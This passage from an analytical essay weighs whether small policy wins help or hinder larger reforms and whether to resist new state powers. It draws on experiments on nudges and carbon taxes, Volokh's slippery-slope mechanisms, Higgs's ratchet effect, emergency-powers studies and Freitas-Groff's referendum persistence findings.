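| Carbon tax, green nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax described as painful, green nudge | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Painful carbon tax, green nudge, new sample | about 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Painful carbon tax, pension nudge | about 400 | 44% | 44% |
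| Carbon tax, green nudge, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security tax, pension nudge, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, green nudge (policy-school graduates) | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Social Security tax, pension nudge (policy-school graduates) | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, green nudge, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Across the environmental experiments, support for the tax dropped by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points when about half of people support it. Some individual results are weak, such as the drops of 8 or 9 points in the second and third rows, which could be chance. But the pattern is consistent, and it appeared among policy-school graduates, over half of whom reported having held a job that influenced policy.

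People seem to have overrated the nudge. In the final experiment, the researchers told one group that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, and 72 percent of that group supported the tax, compared with 60 percent without the message. Telling another group that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes had a similar effect. Neither message made the nudge less popular. Campaigners can therefore counter complacency by saying plainly how little a small measure will achieve.

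The pension nudge had no effect on support for a carbon tax, which suggests that people trade one policy for another only when both address the same problem. Few voters would see a warrant rule as a fix for how Congress works. If the lawyer wins one, voters' support for reforming Congress should not fall much, but their support for other limits on surveillance could.

Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater went much further in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), arguing that behavioural scientists had spent years trying to improve individual choices (the "i-frame") and had drawn attention away from the rules and incentives that shape those choices (the "s-frame"). They added that companies that oppose regulation have encouraged this focus on individuals. The oil company BP, for instance, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

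The experiments on the tax support one part of this claim, but other work is less favourable to it. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that focusing people on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes raised it. Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025), presenting a project of 55 studies, also treated behavioural interventions as a possible way to increase support for carbon pricing, and described evidence on policy support as scarce compared with evidence on behaviour. The size of the crowding-out effect is still uncertain, and so is even its direction outside the original set-up.

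### Farm animals

Animal advocates have the same argument. Some campaign for larger cages or no cages, while others fear that kinder farms will make people comfortable about eating animals. Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur tested this in an experiment published in 2022, in which about 1,500 Americans read different information about farming and then answered questions about whether they opposed it. Reading about welfare reforms produced no clear overall change in their answers. An experiment of that size could miss a small effect in either direction, and the effect of reading about a reform is weak evidence for the effect of living with one.

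Two California votes provide a longer test. In 2008, voters passed Proposition 2, which required that hens, pregnant pigs and calves have room to turn around. Ten years later they passed the stricter Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. About 63 percent voted yes each time. The first law did not prevent the second, which is evidence against the idea that small reforms make people complacent. But support did not grow in between, so the only sign of momentum is that campaigners had learned to ask for more.

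### Do radicals help moderates?

Barkow also worries that radical demands frighten people away from modest reforms. She reports that in the early 1970s, proposals for more community control of the police failed even in liberal Berkeley and Washington, DC, because voters associated them with left-wing radicals. She thinks the slogan "defund the police" did similar damage after 2020 and even led to larger police budgets.

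The Defector writer disputes the second example. Police budgets had been rising for decades, and homicides had increased. Baltimore's mayor reversed his cuts only after a federal judge threatened to fine the city over them, though Barkow attributes his retreat to the slogan. With so many possible causes, neither side can show what effect the slogan had.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments, with about 2,800 people in all, on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Reading about the radical group increased support for the moderate one, whose methods looked milder by comparison.

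However, radical tactics such as property destruction produced the effect, and a radical agenda alone did not. In Barkow's hopeful scenario, the demand to abolish prisons makes other reforms look moderate, but this evidence suggests that the demand alone is not enough.

A study outside the laboratory had a similar result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers could not assign people to hear about the protest, so something else may explain part of the link. Greater support for a moderate organisation also does not by itself produce a new law.

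### Minutes and decades

Nearly all of these experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading something. Momentum and complacency, as Weick and Gorz described them, work mostly through organisations over many years. Allies stay in touch or lose contact, organisers gain skill or take government jobs, and opponents regroup. Surveys that ask people whether they prefer a nudge to a tax don't measure these slower effects, such as a campaign losing its members after it wins the nudge.

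Even public opinion is hard to measure precisely enough. To reliably detect a change of one percentage point in support, an experimenter needs about 39,000 people in each group. The result of the lawyer's formula can depend on a change of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of reform, which no survey could detect. A change in support also wouldn't translate directly into a change in the chance of reform, because Congress often ignores majorities.

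Historical cases cover enough time to show what follows a small reform, but they have no comparison group. In 2020, six years after passing Proposition 47, California's voters rejected an attempt to undo parts of the state's sentencing reforms, which looked like momentum. In 2024, amid anger about shoplifting and drug use, about 68 percent voted for Proposition 36, which restored harsher penalties for some repeat offenders. There is no way to know whether voters would have been more or less punitive without Proposition 47. The almost 4,700 people released under it had left prison years before the 2024 vote.

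## Why oppose one more state power when the state is already badly checked?

So far the lawyer's small project has mostly been a repair. It could instead be an attempt to stop an **expansion of state power**, meaning a new legal authority, technical capability or practice that lets a government do to people what it could not do before. Someone who thinks the state already does great harm, and will not be reformed soon, may feel that one more power hardly matters. People who resist expansions one at a time disagree, usually for some mixture of these reasons:

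1. A new power does harm of its own, however much harm the state already does.
2. Weak checks make a new power more dangerous.
3. Adopting one power makes the next easier to adopt.
4. Some powers damage the press, the courts, elections or private dissent, through which any later reform would have to come.
5. Later office-holders inherit the power.

None of these reasons depends on anyone being able to reform the state. Each applies only to some powers, so a campaigner has to check which ones apply to the power in question.

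### Harm on top of existing harm

A city with 10,000 burglaries a year still has reason to prevent the next one, because the total does not reduce the next victim's loss. Likewise, a person detained under a new police power loses as much liberty whether or not the state mistreats other people.

But the harm a new power does can depend on the powers officials already have. If two existing powers let them read a group's emails, a third that covers nobody else adds almost nothing, and blocking it would protect nobody. So a campaigner has to identify the people whom only the new power would cover.

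Existing powers can also make a new one worse. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave an example on the podcast EconTalk (2026). Weather and other phone apps sell records of where their users go. US agencies can buy these records, and much of national security law does not count the purchase as surveillance. Most people had little to fear from this while a human analyst had to spend hours on each person. If 1,000 analysts could each profile two people a week, they would cover about 100,000 people a year, while AI systems doing the same work might cover the whole population. The government would gain this capability without any change in the law, and it would be dangerous mainly because the data were already for sale.

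### Weak checks

Suppose a power would bring benefits worth 20, and abuse of it would cost 100.

> Net value = 20 − (chance of abuse × 100)

The power is worth 15 if strong checks keep the chance of abuse at 5 percent, and −10 if weak checks let it rise to 30 percent. Its expected benefit and harm are equal at 20 percent, so the same statute could be worth passing in one country and defeating in another. Someone who believes that oversight has collapsed should therefore be more willing to fight a new power than someone who believes it works.

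The relevant checks are the ones on this particular power. Even if a legislature cannot pass a budget, judges may still examine every wiretap application carefully, so the chance of abuse may be low. But a badly run agency may deliver less than the promised 20, which would make the power less worthwhile even if nobody abused it.

Conditions on a power are also worth more when checks are weak. If a warrant rule cut the chance of abuse from 30 percent to 10, it would raise the power's value from −10 to 10. Where the chance is already 5 percent, a rule that cut it to 2 percent would raise the value by only 3. These figures assume officials obey the rule, which critics of single campaigns doubt.

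### How one step makes the next easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) considers someone who likes one decision but opposes a further step. That person can draw a line between the two, but other voters, judges and legislators will decide whether to keep to it. Volokh therefore looks for ways in which the first decision makes it more likely that others will take the further step. Defenders of a modest power often say that people can refuse if officials later ask for too much, but Volokh thinks this overlooks who will be deciding.

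One state power can make another easier to adopt by lowering its cost. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 30 percent of the people who like cameras in principle find them too expensive. He assumes that changing the law takes about 55 percent support because legislatures favour the status quo.

| What voters want, ignoring cost | Share of voters | Vote for plain cameras | Vote for cameras with face recognition from the start | Vote to add face recognition once the cameras are up |
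|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras without face recognition | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Face recognition would lose a vote if someone proposed it at the start. But plain cameras win, and once the city has paid for them, face recognition wins too, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. Plain cameras could not have passed without the voters who wanted cameras but not face recognition, and those voters end up with what they most opposed.

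The searches the lawyer wants to limit have a similar history. Once Americans' messages are in the Section 702 databases, the FBI can search them with very little effort.

A new state power can also weaken existing legal limits on the state. Searching every home for guns would violate the US Constitution, but a register of owners might give a judge enough reason to approve searches of the homes on it. A gun register could therefore make a later ban easier to enforce, even if nobody intended that.

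Volokh describes several other mechanisms. In one, some people would rather keep marijuana legal but, once it is banned, hate to see others break the law. In his invented figures, a strictly enforced ban would fail at the outset, with 50 percent of the vote. A lightly enforced ban would pass with 60 percent, and a later move to strict enforcement would also get 60 percent, because some opponents of the ban would now want it enforced.

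A wish for equal treatment can have the same effect. If a state gives parents vouchers for private schools but excludes religious ones, some voters who opposed vouchers may decide that including every school is fairer than excluding some.

People also tend to assume that an existing rule is a good one. In 1979 the Supreme Court let the police record the numbers a person dialled without getting a warrant. In 2001 Congress debated whether the government could track email addresses and web pages in the same way. Most people on both sides took the telephone rule for granted and argued about whether the internet was similar. The court had relied partly on callers knowing that phone companies kept records of the numbers they dialled, but this reason had dropped out of the debate.

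Small steps may also attract little opposition. Few Americans own .50-calibre rifles, so most would not bother to fight a ban on them, and anyone who did might look like an extremist. Journalists also lose interest, so they seldom cover the sixth or seventh step in a series.

A step can also create a group that wants the next one. If Congress legalised marijuana sales but banned advertising, the new industry would have money to lobby against the ban. Similarly, a new agency has employees who benefit when it grows.

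Finally, winning can make a movement look strong. Legislators can only guess how much a lobby can hurt them, so they judge by its recent results. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress had been broken.

These are plausible explanations rather than findings. Volokh says the subject needs empirical research, and that a first step can also make a later one less likely. He lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and thinks only two are fairly plausible, both by lowering the cost of confiscation. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another article on such arguments, also says that a first step makes the next more likely but not inevitable. A campaigner who warns of a slippery slope should therefore be able to say which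 mechanism would operate.

Which mechanism matters most depends partly on how much people trust the state. Volokh expects an existing rule to influence opinion most where the public trusts the legal system, so this effect should be weaker for rules made by a Congress that few people respect. But a distrusted government can switch on face recognition as cheaply as a trusted one. In a badly checked state, the lawyer should probably worry more about databases, equipment and staff than about the public getting used to new powers.

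Fear of the next step can also lead people to reject a measure that would have done good by itself. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right that rules out the further step can free people to accept the first one. He also defends a presumption against small changes where the later step would be very bad, though a large enough benefit can overcome it. A constitutional guarantee reassures people less when they doubt that courts will enforce it, so people in a badly checked state will reject useful measures more often.

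### Powers that make later reform harder

Some powers let officials obstruct the people who would otherwise correct them, for example by identifying a journalist's sources or deciding who may vote. The lawyer can estimate this harm with the same figures she used for small reforms. If a reformed Congress is worth 1,000,000 units, and a surveillance power lowers the chance of getting one by 1 in 10,000, the power does an extra 100 units of expected harm. A power that looked worth 15 units is then worth −85.

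Kuran's thresholds show how a small amount of fear could do this. Suppose that, in the group where all ten House members spoke out, the member who was waiting for one colleague to speak now waits for two, because officials might be reading his messages. Only one member then speaks out instead of ten. Nobody could report the harm, because the only sign of it is that a protest did not happen.

Governments often seek such powers in wartime. Crawford and Lutz (2025) observe that war and preparation for it tend to concentrate power, increase secrecy and leave people fewer opportunities to dissent.

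Abuse of power can make reform more likely. Watergate helped elect the Democrats who weakened the House committee chairs in 1975. But reporters, judges and congressional investigators had to expose the scandal first, so the powers most damaging to reform are those that help officials hide what they do. A power to quarantine travellers in an epidemic may be dangerous in other ways, but it does little to prevent the reform of Congress.

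Predictions that a democracy will soon be beyond repair also need caution. According to the Journal of Democracy's *Debate* (2022) on why democracies survive, democracies that weakened between 1920 and 2019 survived more often than they collapsed. Wealth and competition between parties both seem to protect them. This makes it less likely that one more power will end American democracy. The power could still do harm, because a country can keep its elections and lose a reform it would otherwise have won.

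### Who inherits the power

People often support a new power because they trust the president who will use it first. Suppose that president has a 5 percent chance of abusing it, and each of the next three has a 30 percent chance. If the benefits and costs above are for one presidency, the power is worth 15 under the first president and −10 under each of the others, for a total of −15. If it expired when the first president left, the total would be 15. The total therefore depends on whether powers outlast the reasons given for them.

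As a congressman, James Sensenbrenner helped pass the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2021 he complained that the law now threatened parents who objected to what public schools were teaching, and wrote that nobody in Congress could have imagined such a use (Econlib, 2021). Even if he overstated the threat, he could no longer control how other people interpreted the law.

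Officials who inherit a power may also use it well, so inheritance is not always a drawback. But it is a reason to oppose a power whose supporters trust the person in office more than the office itself. Ball thinks a Democratic administration would do much the same things as Trump's, in a more gentlemanly way. Anyone who agrees has little reason to expect a change of party to make a dangerous power safe.

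### Why erosion by small steps is hard to resist

Suppose a government takes ten steps, each of which harms the public by 2 units, and resisting any one step would harm the public by 5 units. At each step, people would be 3 units worse off if they resisted, so they let it pass. After ten steps they have lost 20 units, four times the harm of resisting once.

Opponents could do better by fighting at the start if a win also stopped the steps that would have followed. That depends on how often officials try again. The table shows the net gain from fighting at the start, which is 2 for each step prevented, minus 5 for each fight.

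| Fights needed to hold the line | If people start before any steps | If they start after four steps | If they start after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | +7 | −1 |
| 2 | +10 | +2 | −6 |
| 3 | +5 | −3 | −11 |
| 4 | 0 | −8 | −16 |

Fighting early is worthwhile if people have to defend the line fewer than four times. After eight steps, even one fight is not worth it. People who wait until the danger is obvious may then be right to give up, even though giving up earlier would have been a mistake.

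A campaigner who fights alone usually loses, so it helps if people know in advance which step they should all protest against. Strangers can recognise when the state breaks a rule like "no search without a judge's approval". If the rule is "no more than a reasonable number of exceptions", each person will think a different exception is one too many.

The calculation also assumes that people know there will be ten steps. Suppose the first step costs 2 and the other nine may not follow. A fight that is certain to settle the matter is worth its cost of 5 only if the chance that they will follow is more than 1 in 6. If the fight has just a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that the other steps will follow must be above 44 percent. Volokh's mechanisms help people estimate that chance.

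Political scientists have found this pattern in real governments. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman draw on sixteen cases in which elected rulers weakened the limits on their own power. They identify three causes: polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and abuses in small increments, which "divide and disorient oppositions".

Voters' expectations can make the problem worse. In a model by Grillo and Prato (2019), voters value democratic norms but judge a leader against what they expect. A leader can therefore threaten something drastic and then partly back down. Suppose the leader announces an attack on the courts that would harm voters by 10 units, then settles for one that harms them by 4. Voters are relieved, although they are 4 units worse off than before. In the model, voters punish sudden, serious attacks, but elections do not protect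 a country against gradual ones.

### Two models of gradual power-taking

Some formal models are about whether voters will stop a leader who gradually takes power, and others are about whether another branch of government will. Grillo et al., who review these theories, put the model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski in the first category and the one by William Howell, Kenneth Shepsle and Stephane Wolton in the second.

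Luo and Przeworski, in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, define backsliding as a process in which the government takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it by democratic means. They ask why people who will suffer from this do not react in time. They conclude that democracy is safe when voters find the rival politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive, and vulnerable under what they call populism and polarisation. Part of the reason is that people who greatly prefer the current leader think they lose little when it becomes harder to vote that leader out.

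That weakens the case for relying on a known line. In the example with ten steps, everybody agreed each step was a loss. If half the country sees the steps as gains, a campaigner may have to persuade those people that the same power will one day belong to a leader they fear.

Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020), in *Executive Absolutism*, describe a contest between a politician, usually a president, and a court. They assume that:

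- The president always wants more authority, and in each period can claim some.
- The court would like the president to have less than full authority, but it also wants presidents to be able to deal with crises, which occur at random and can be severe.
- If the court approves a claim, no later court can take that authority back.
- If the court rejects a claim, the president keeps the authority already gained but can never get more.

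In every equilibrium of this model, the president's authority grows until it is complete, even though the president starts with almost none and the court can stop the process at any time.

For example, suppose the court thinks the ideal amount of presidential authority is 40 out of 100. The president has 50 and asks for 52, which the court expects to do harm worth 1 a year. Refusing would limit all later presidents to 50. The court thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster in which that limit would do harm worth 300, an expected harm of 3 a year, so it approves the claim. When the president then asks for 54, the court faces the same choice, and it never uses its power to refuse because refusing is so drastic.

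Howell and colleagues also tried a less drastic rule for rejected claims and added competitive elections, and authority still accumulated. Their model shows that the lawyer can't rely on judges who worry about the next emergency, but it leaves out Congress, political parties and public opinion, so it doesn't show that a campaign like hers would fail. Real courts can also overturn their own decisions, which the model doesn't allow.

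A president may take a new power without asking first. *The Politician's Province* (Howell and Wolton, 2018) studies politicians who act without authorisation in the hope of setting a precedent. Someone who watches only for new bills will miss these expansions of power.

### Dean Ball's "Clawed"

Ball's March 2026 essay "Clawed" compares the American republic to his father, whom he watched die in a hospice. It describes a decline that has lasted most of Ball's life and that he does not blame on any one president or party. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes his view that the machinery of the republic is "in such disrepair that it is hard to see how it lasts".

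Ball was responding to the government's punishment of the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits in a military contract on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. Ball thought the government could fairly object to a private company setting such limits, but could not fairly try to destroy the company for it.

In the essay, Ball says that people who want something done soon no longer rely on passing a law. Yet he told EconTalk that if the limits mattered so much to Anthropic, it should have refused to sell to the military until Congress had written them into statute. Congress hardly passes any laws, but Ball wants limits partly because he has a low opinion of the republic. He said he has trouble trusting an unfettered executive to govern AI, trouble he might not have had in 1923.

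Ball thinks the republic has died and been reborn more than once, and he hopes it will be again. If that happens, the new republic will inherit whatever surveillance systems the old one built. This is a reason to resist them, although his comparison with a dying man could suggest that resistance is pointless, since refusing one more drug will not save a hospice patient.

Ball also has a reason to think that written limits can work even while Congress does not, since he regards the courts as the one branch that still functions. If judges enforce the law as written, officials who expect to end up in court have a reason to obey it. Congress would have to pass the limit only once, though LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that agencies make a great many choices when they build and use an AI system, and that Congress has limited ability to regulate these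 in advance.

Ball's argument is weakest on enforcement. He says Biden and Trump both ignored parts of court rulings, and judges depend on the executive to carry out their decisions. If presidents openly disobeyed the courts, a warrant clause would still help FBI agents who wanted to refuse an illegal order, because they could cite the law, but it would do little to restrain the others.

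## Do new state powers outlast the reasons given for them?

The power in the example that passed through four presidencies was worth having only if it expired with the first. Supporters often promise that a new power will be temporary, since they want it for a particular war, attack or epidemic. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments usually keep part of what they gain this way. He called this the **ratchet effect**, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

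### Higgs's five stages

Higgs divided each episode into five stages. Suppose postal censors open 100 letters a week in peacetime.

1. Before the crisis, the number grows slowly.
2. War breaks out, the public wants action, and the government expands the programme.
3. The programme levels off at a wartime peak of 1,000 letters.
4. The war ends and the government cuts back.
5. The number settles at 400 and grows slowly from there.

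The war caused only part of the rise from 100 to 400 censors. If the number would have reached 150 by then anyway, the war accounts for 250. Nobody can observe that 150, so any measurement of a ratchet depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis.

Higgs, writing for Econlib, gives two main reasons why governments don't fully cut back. Wartime powers tend to remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. People's beliefs also change, and many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had come to favour it by 1945, after living with it.

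Economists usually measure a government by its spending as a share of the economy. Higgs thinks this misses its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power (its authority and capacity to coerce people). The Social Security Act of 1935 increased both but had little effect on federal spending for two decades. Staff counts can mislead in the same way. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) reports that the number of federal employees rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per person fell. Yet the Federal Register, which contains the government's rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages a year to more than 90,000. A surveillance power may hardly appear in a budget, since searching a database for one more American costs almost nothing.

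Higgs's own spending figures fit his theory only in part:

| Government spending as % of GDP | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |

After the First World War, government spending in Britain and the United States was much higher than before, while in neutral Sweden it had hardly changed. But Sweden also stayed out of the Second World War, and by 1960 its government was spending about as much as Britain's. Higgs accepts that industrialisation, wider voting rights and socialist ideas also made governments grow. His claim that crises add to this trend is harder to test than a claim that they explain it.

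The economist Warren Samuels thought Higgs had neglected such alternative explanations, relied on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, and misjudged how far "command and control" extends. For Samuels, a court that enforces a landlord's right to evict a tenant uses state power, just as a rent controller does. Some of what Higgs counts as growth would then be a change in whose rights the state enforces. This is a serious objection to counting economic regulations as growth. It matters less for a power to read private messages, because no court was previously enforcing anyone's right to read them.

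### Economic crises and the pandemic

In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2019), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode studied 69 countries that had growth crises between 1975 and 2015 to see whether crisis policies became permanent. They found that government size and regulation rose more after a crisis when the left was in office. They also found "some evidence" that certain crisis policies became permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. Rollback seemed possible, but on average right-wing governments did not clearly undo what the left had added.

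Bjørnskov and Rode's conclusion softened after their first draft. *And Yet It Grows* (2016) used data on 68 countries up to 2010 and reported "clear evidence of policy ratchets in all policy areas". Their 2017 summary, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, added that rollbacks seemed possible only during long periods of economic growth.

One of their explanations is the "transitional gains trap". Suppose a city limits the number of taxis. The first licence holders make large profits, but later drivers pay them, say, $200,000 for a licence and then earn an ordinary living. Ending the limit would wipe out the value of those licences, so the later drivers fight to keep a rule that never enriched them. Surveillance powers have no licence holders, though agency staff and contractors may defend them for similar reasons. The panel covers spending and economic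 regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about police or intelligence powers.

Four papers in a 2025 symposium extend the theory to new cases. Hall and Yonk introduced them in *The Independent Review*, a journal that Higgs once edited.

- Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue in *The Nuclear Ratchet* that the Second World War and the Cold War together built up the American nuclear arsenal. They also have to explain why the government began to reduce it in the mid-1960s, and they credit ideology as one constraint.
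- Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm describe the United States and China as each treating the other's expansion as a crisis, which leaves little time for either to cut back.
- Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March point out that the US government kept funding Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency ended and demand had fallen sharply.
- Mikayla Novak explains how people who profit from crisis measures combine with people who defend them on moral grounds.

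The papers study cases chosen to suit the theory, so they can't show how often ratchets occur. The vaccine case is also ambiguous, because the disease persisted after the emergency ended.

Another test used counts of regulations in American states. According to *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, Covid-related regulation grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021, mostly in Democratic states. But the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures stop too early to show a ratchet, which appears only when governments have had a chance to cut back and haven't.

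### Emergencies and democratic decline

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they reported that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In their revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure rose to 75 percent. The 75 percent figure is the better one to quote, because Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, list the revised version as the same paper as the article in the journal *Comparative Politics*. The increase is relative, so if a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, its chance would be 3.5 percent under a state of emergency.

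In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), Lührmann and Rooney describe using ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown, which they matched with declared emergencies. They allowed for economic development and inequality, among other things. Even so, they wrote only that emergencies "coincide" with decline, and called them both a symptom and an accelerator. A president who already means to weaken the courts may well declare an emergency, and might have weakened them without one.

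Natural disasters help to separate these possibilities, because they happen whether or not a president is ambitious. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Those declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared after domestic events caused by people were. If emergency powers always caused decline by themselves, emergencies declared after floods and earthquakes should have led to it too. This suggests that much depends on why leaders want the powers, though they may also take narrower powers after a flood than after a riot.

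In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) suspect that governments use natural disasters as a pretext for gaining power. They found more harm to basic rights where emergencies were easier to declare. Peltz found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

Nadav Dagan and Daphne Benvenisty of the Israel Democracy Institute compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey in detail, all once stable democracies that later declined (*Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, 2026). They included no country that used emergency powers and stayed healthy, so the comparison shows how emergencies can speed up decline, but not how often they do. They acknowledge that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

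Hungary is the clearest case of a power outlasting its reason. From 2015 its government used successive emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often gained powers unrelated to the crisis. In Turkey, rule by decree continued even after the emergency formally ended in 2018, two years after a failed coup, because the country had adopted a new constitution during the emergency that let President Erdoğan keep issuing decrees.

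In the 1970s, Indira Gandhi's government amended India's constitution to limit judges' review of emergency declarations. But voters removed her in 1977, and the next government reversed the amendment.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) covers 850 emergencies across a much larger number of countries and finds that a fair share of countries quickly regained their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. Countries took longer if their constitutions gave the executive more power during an emergency, and some may never have fully recovered in practice. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024) counts 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 percent, as unlawful, including emergencies kept going past their legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies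 and in countries with a stronger rule of law, according to *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026). A country's good record may therefore protect it less than people expect when a crisis is large enough.

### Eight hundred close votes

All these comparisons have trouble separating the effect of adopting a power from the conditions that led a government to adopt it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided much of this trouble by studying more than 800 policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in American state referendums since 1900 (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

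Freitas-Groff used a regression-discontinuity design, comparing measures whose vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent. A measure that gets 50.1 percent of the vote is much like one that gets 49.9 percent, and rain on polling day could have reversed their results, but only the first becomes law. If measures that narrowly passed are much more likely to be in force decades later than those that narrowly failed, passing them is almost certainly the reason.

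A century later, just under 80 percent of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. **Persistence**, meaning how much more likely a measure is to be in force years later because it was adopted, was therefore about 40 percentage points. Most of the failed measures that later passed did so in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap closed very slowly.

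Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum brings a question into the news, but interest then drops back to its usual level, and few people campaign to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies created their own support, although Higgs thought that living under an enlarged government changes people's beliefs. Measures that affected more people directly, or had more news coverage before the campaign, persisted less. Campaigners may therefore get a bad law repealed sooner by keeping it in the news.

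Narrowly defeated land conservation measures often return to the ballot. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average and to pass about 0.28 more, so more than half of the extra attempts succeeded.

Several limits matter for someone fighting a surveillance power:

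- The method measures only close votes. Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that persistence after a century is about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support, because they tend to pass eventually.
- State referendums rarely create security powers, which mostly come from legislatures, presidents and agencies. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums.
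- In Congress, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form.
- The data include later versions of the same policy but can miss a different policy that does the same job. If an agency lost a power to demand phone records and began buying them instead, a study like this could count the power as defeated.

### What forty points are worth

People who estimate the value of a political campaign have often assumed that a win only brings a change forward by about five years. Suppose a power would do 10 units of harm in each year it is in force. If blocking it merely delays it by five years, the campaign prevents 50 units of harm. If blocking it makes it 40 points less likely to be in force throughout the next 50 years, the result is four times as large:

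> Harm prevented = 0.40 × 50 years × 10 a year = 200

The gain from blocking a power depends on whether it, or a weaker version, is adopted later. Suppose the power does 10 units of harm in each year it is in force. If it passes, it has an 80 percent chance of being in force in any year, and if it is blocked, a 40 percent chance. Blocking it then cuts the expected harm from 8 units a year to 4. Now suppose Congress adopts a version half as harmful in the years when the blocked power is not in force. That adds 0.6 × 5, or 3 units a year, so blocking the power reduces the expected harm by only 1 unit a year.

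| What happens after the power is blocked | Harm prevented over 50 years |
|---|---|
| The full power returns after five years | 50 |
| It is 40 points less likely to be in force throughout | 200 |
| The same, but a half-strength version replaces it in half of the remaining cases | 125 |
| The same, but a half-strength version replaces it in all of the remaining cases | 50 |
| Its supporters never try again, so it is 60 points less likely to be in force | 300 |

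The 60 points in the last row come from Freitas-Groff's rough estimate of the effect of a single successful campaign if nobody tries again. It relies on the strong assumption that passing a measure on the first attempt has the same lasting effect as passing it on a later attempt.

If the lawyer joins the campaign and raises the chance of blocking the power from 50 to 55 percent, her year prevents 10 units of harm on the long estimate and 2.5 on the short one. In the earlier example, a year spent on reforming Congress was worth 10 units on the pessimistic assumption and 100 on the optimistic one. Blocking a power that would last a long time can therefore be worth as much as structural reform, but in this example only if the pessimistic assumption about reform is right.

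Communications technology also changes a lot in fifty years, so a power over telephone records may do little harm once people stop making phone calls, unless its wording covers whatever they use instead.

### Section 215 and other powers that lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI get court orders for business records and other "tangible things" in investigations into terrorism and spying. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise the bulk collection, and Congress ended the programme the next month and replaced it with a narrower one. The NSA abandoned the replacement in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

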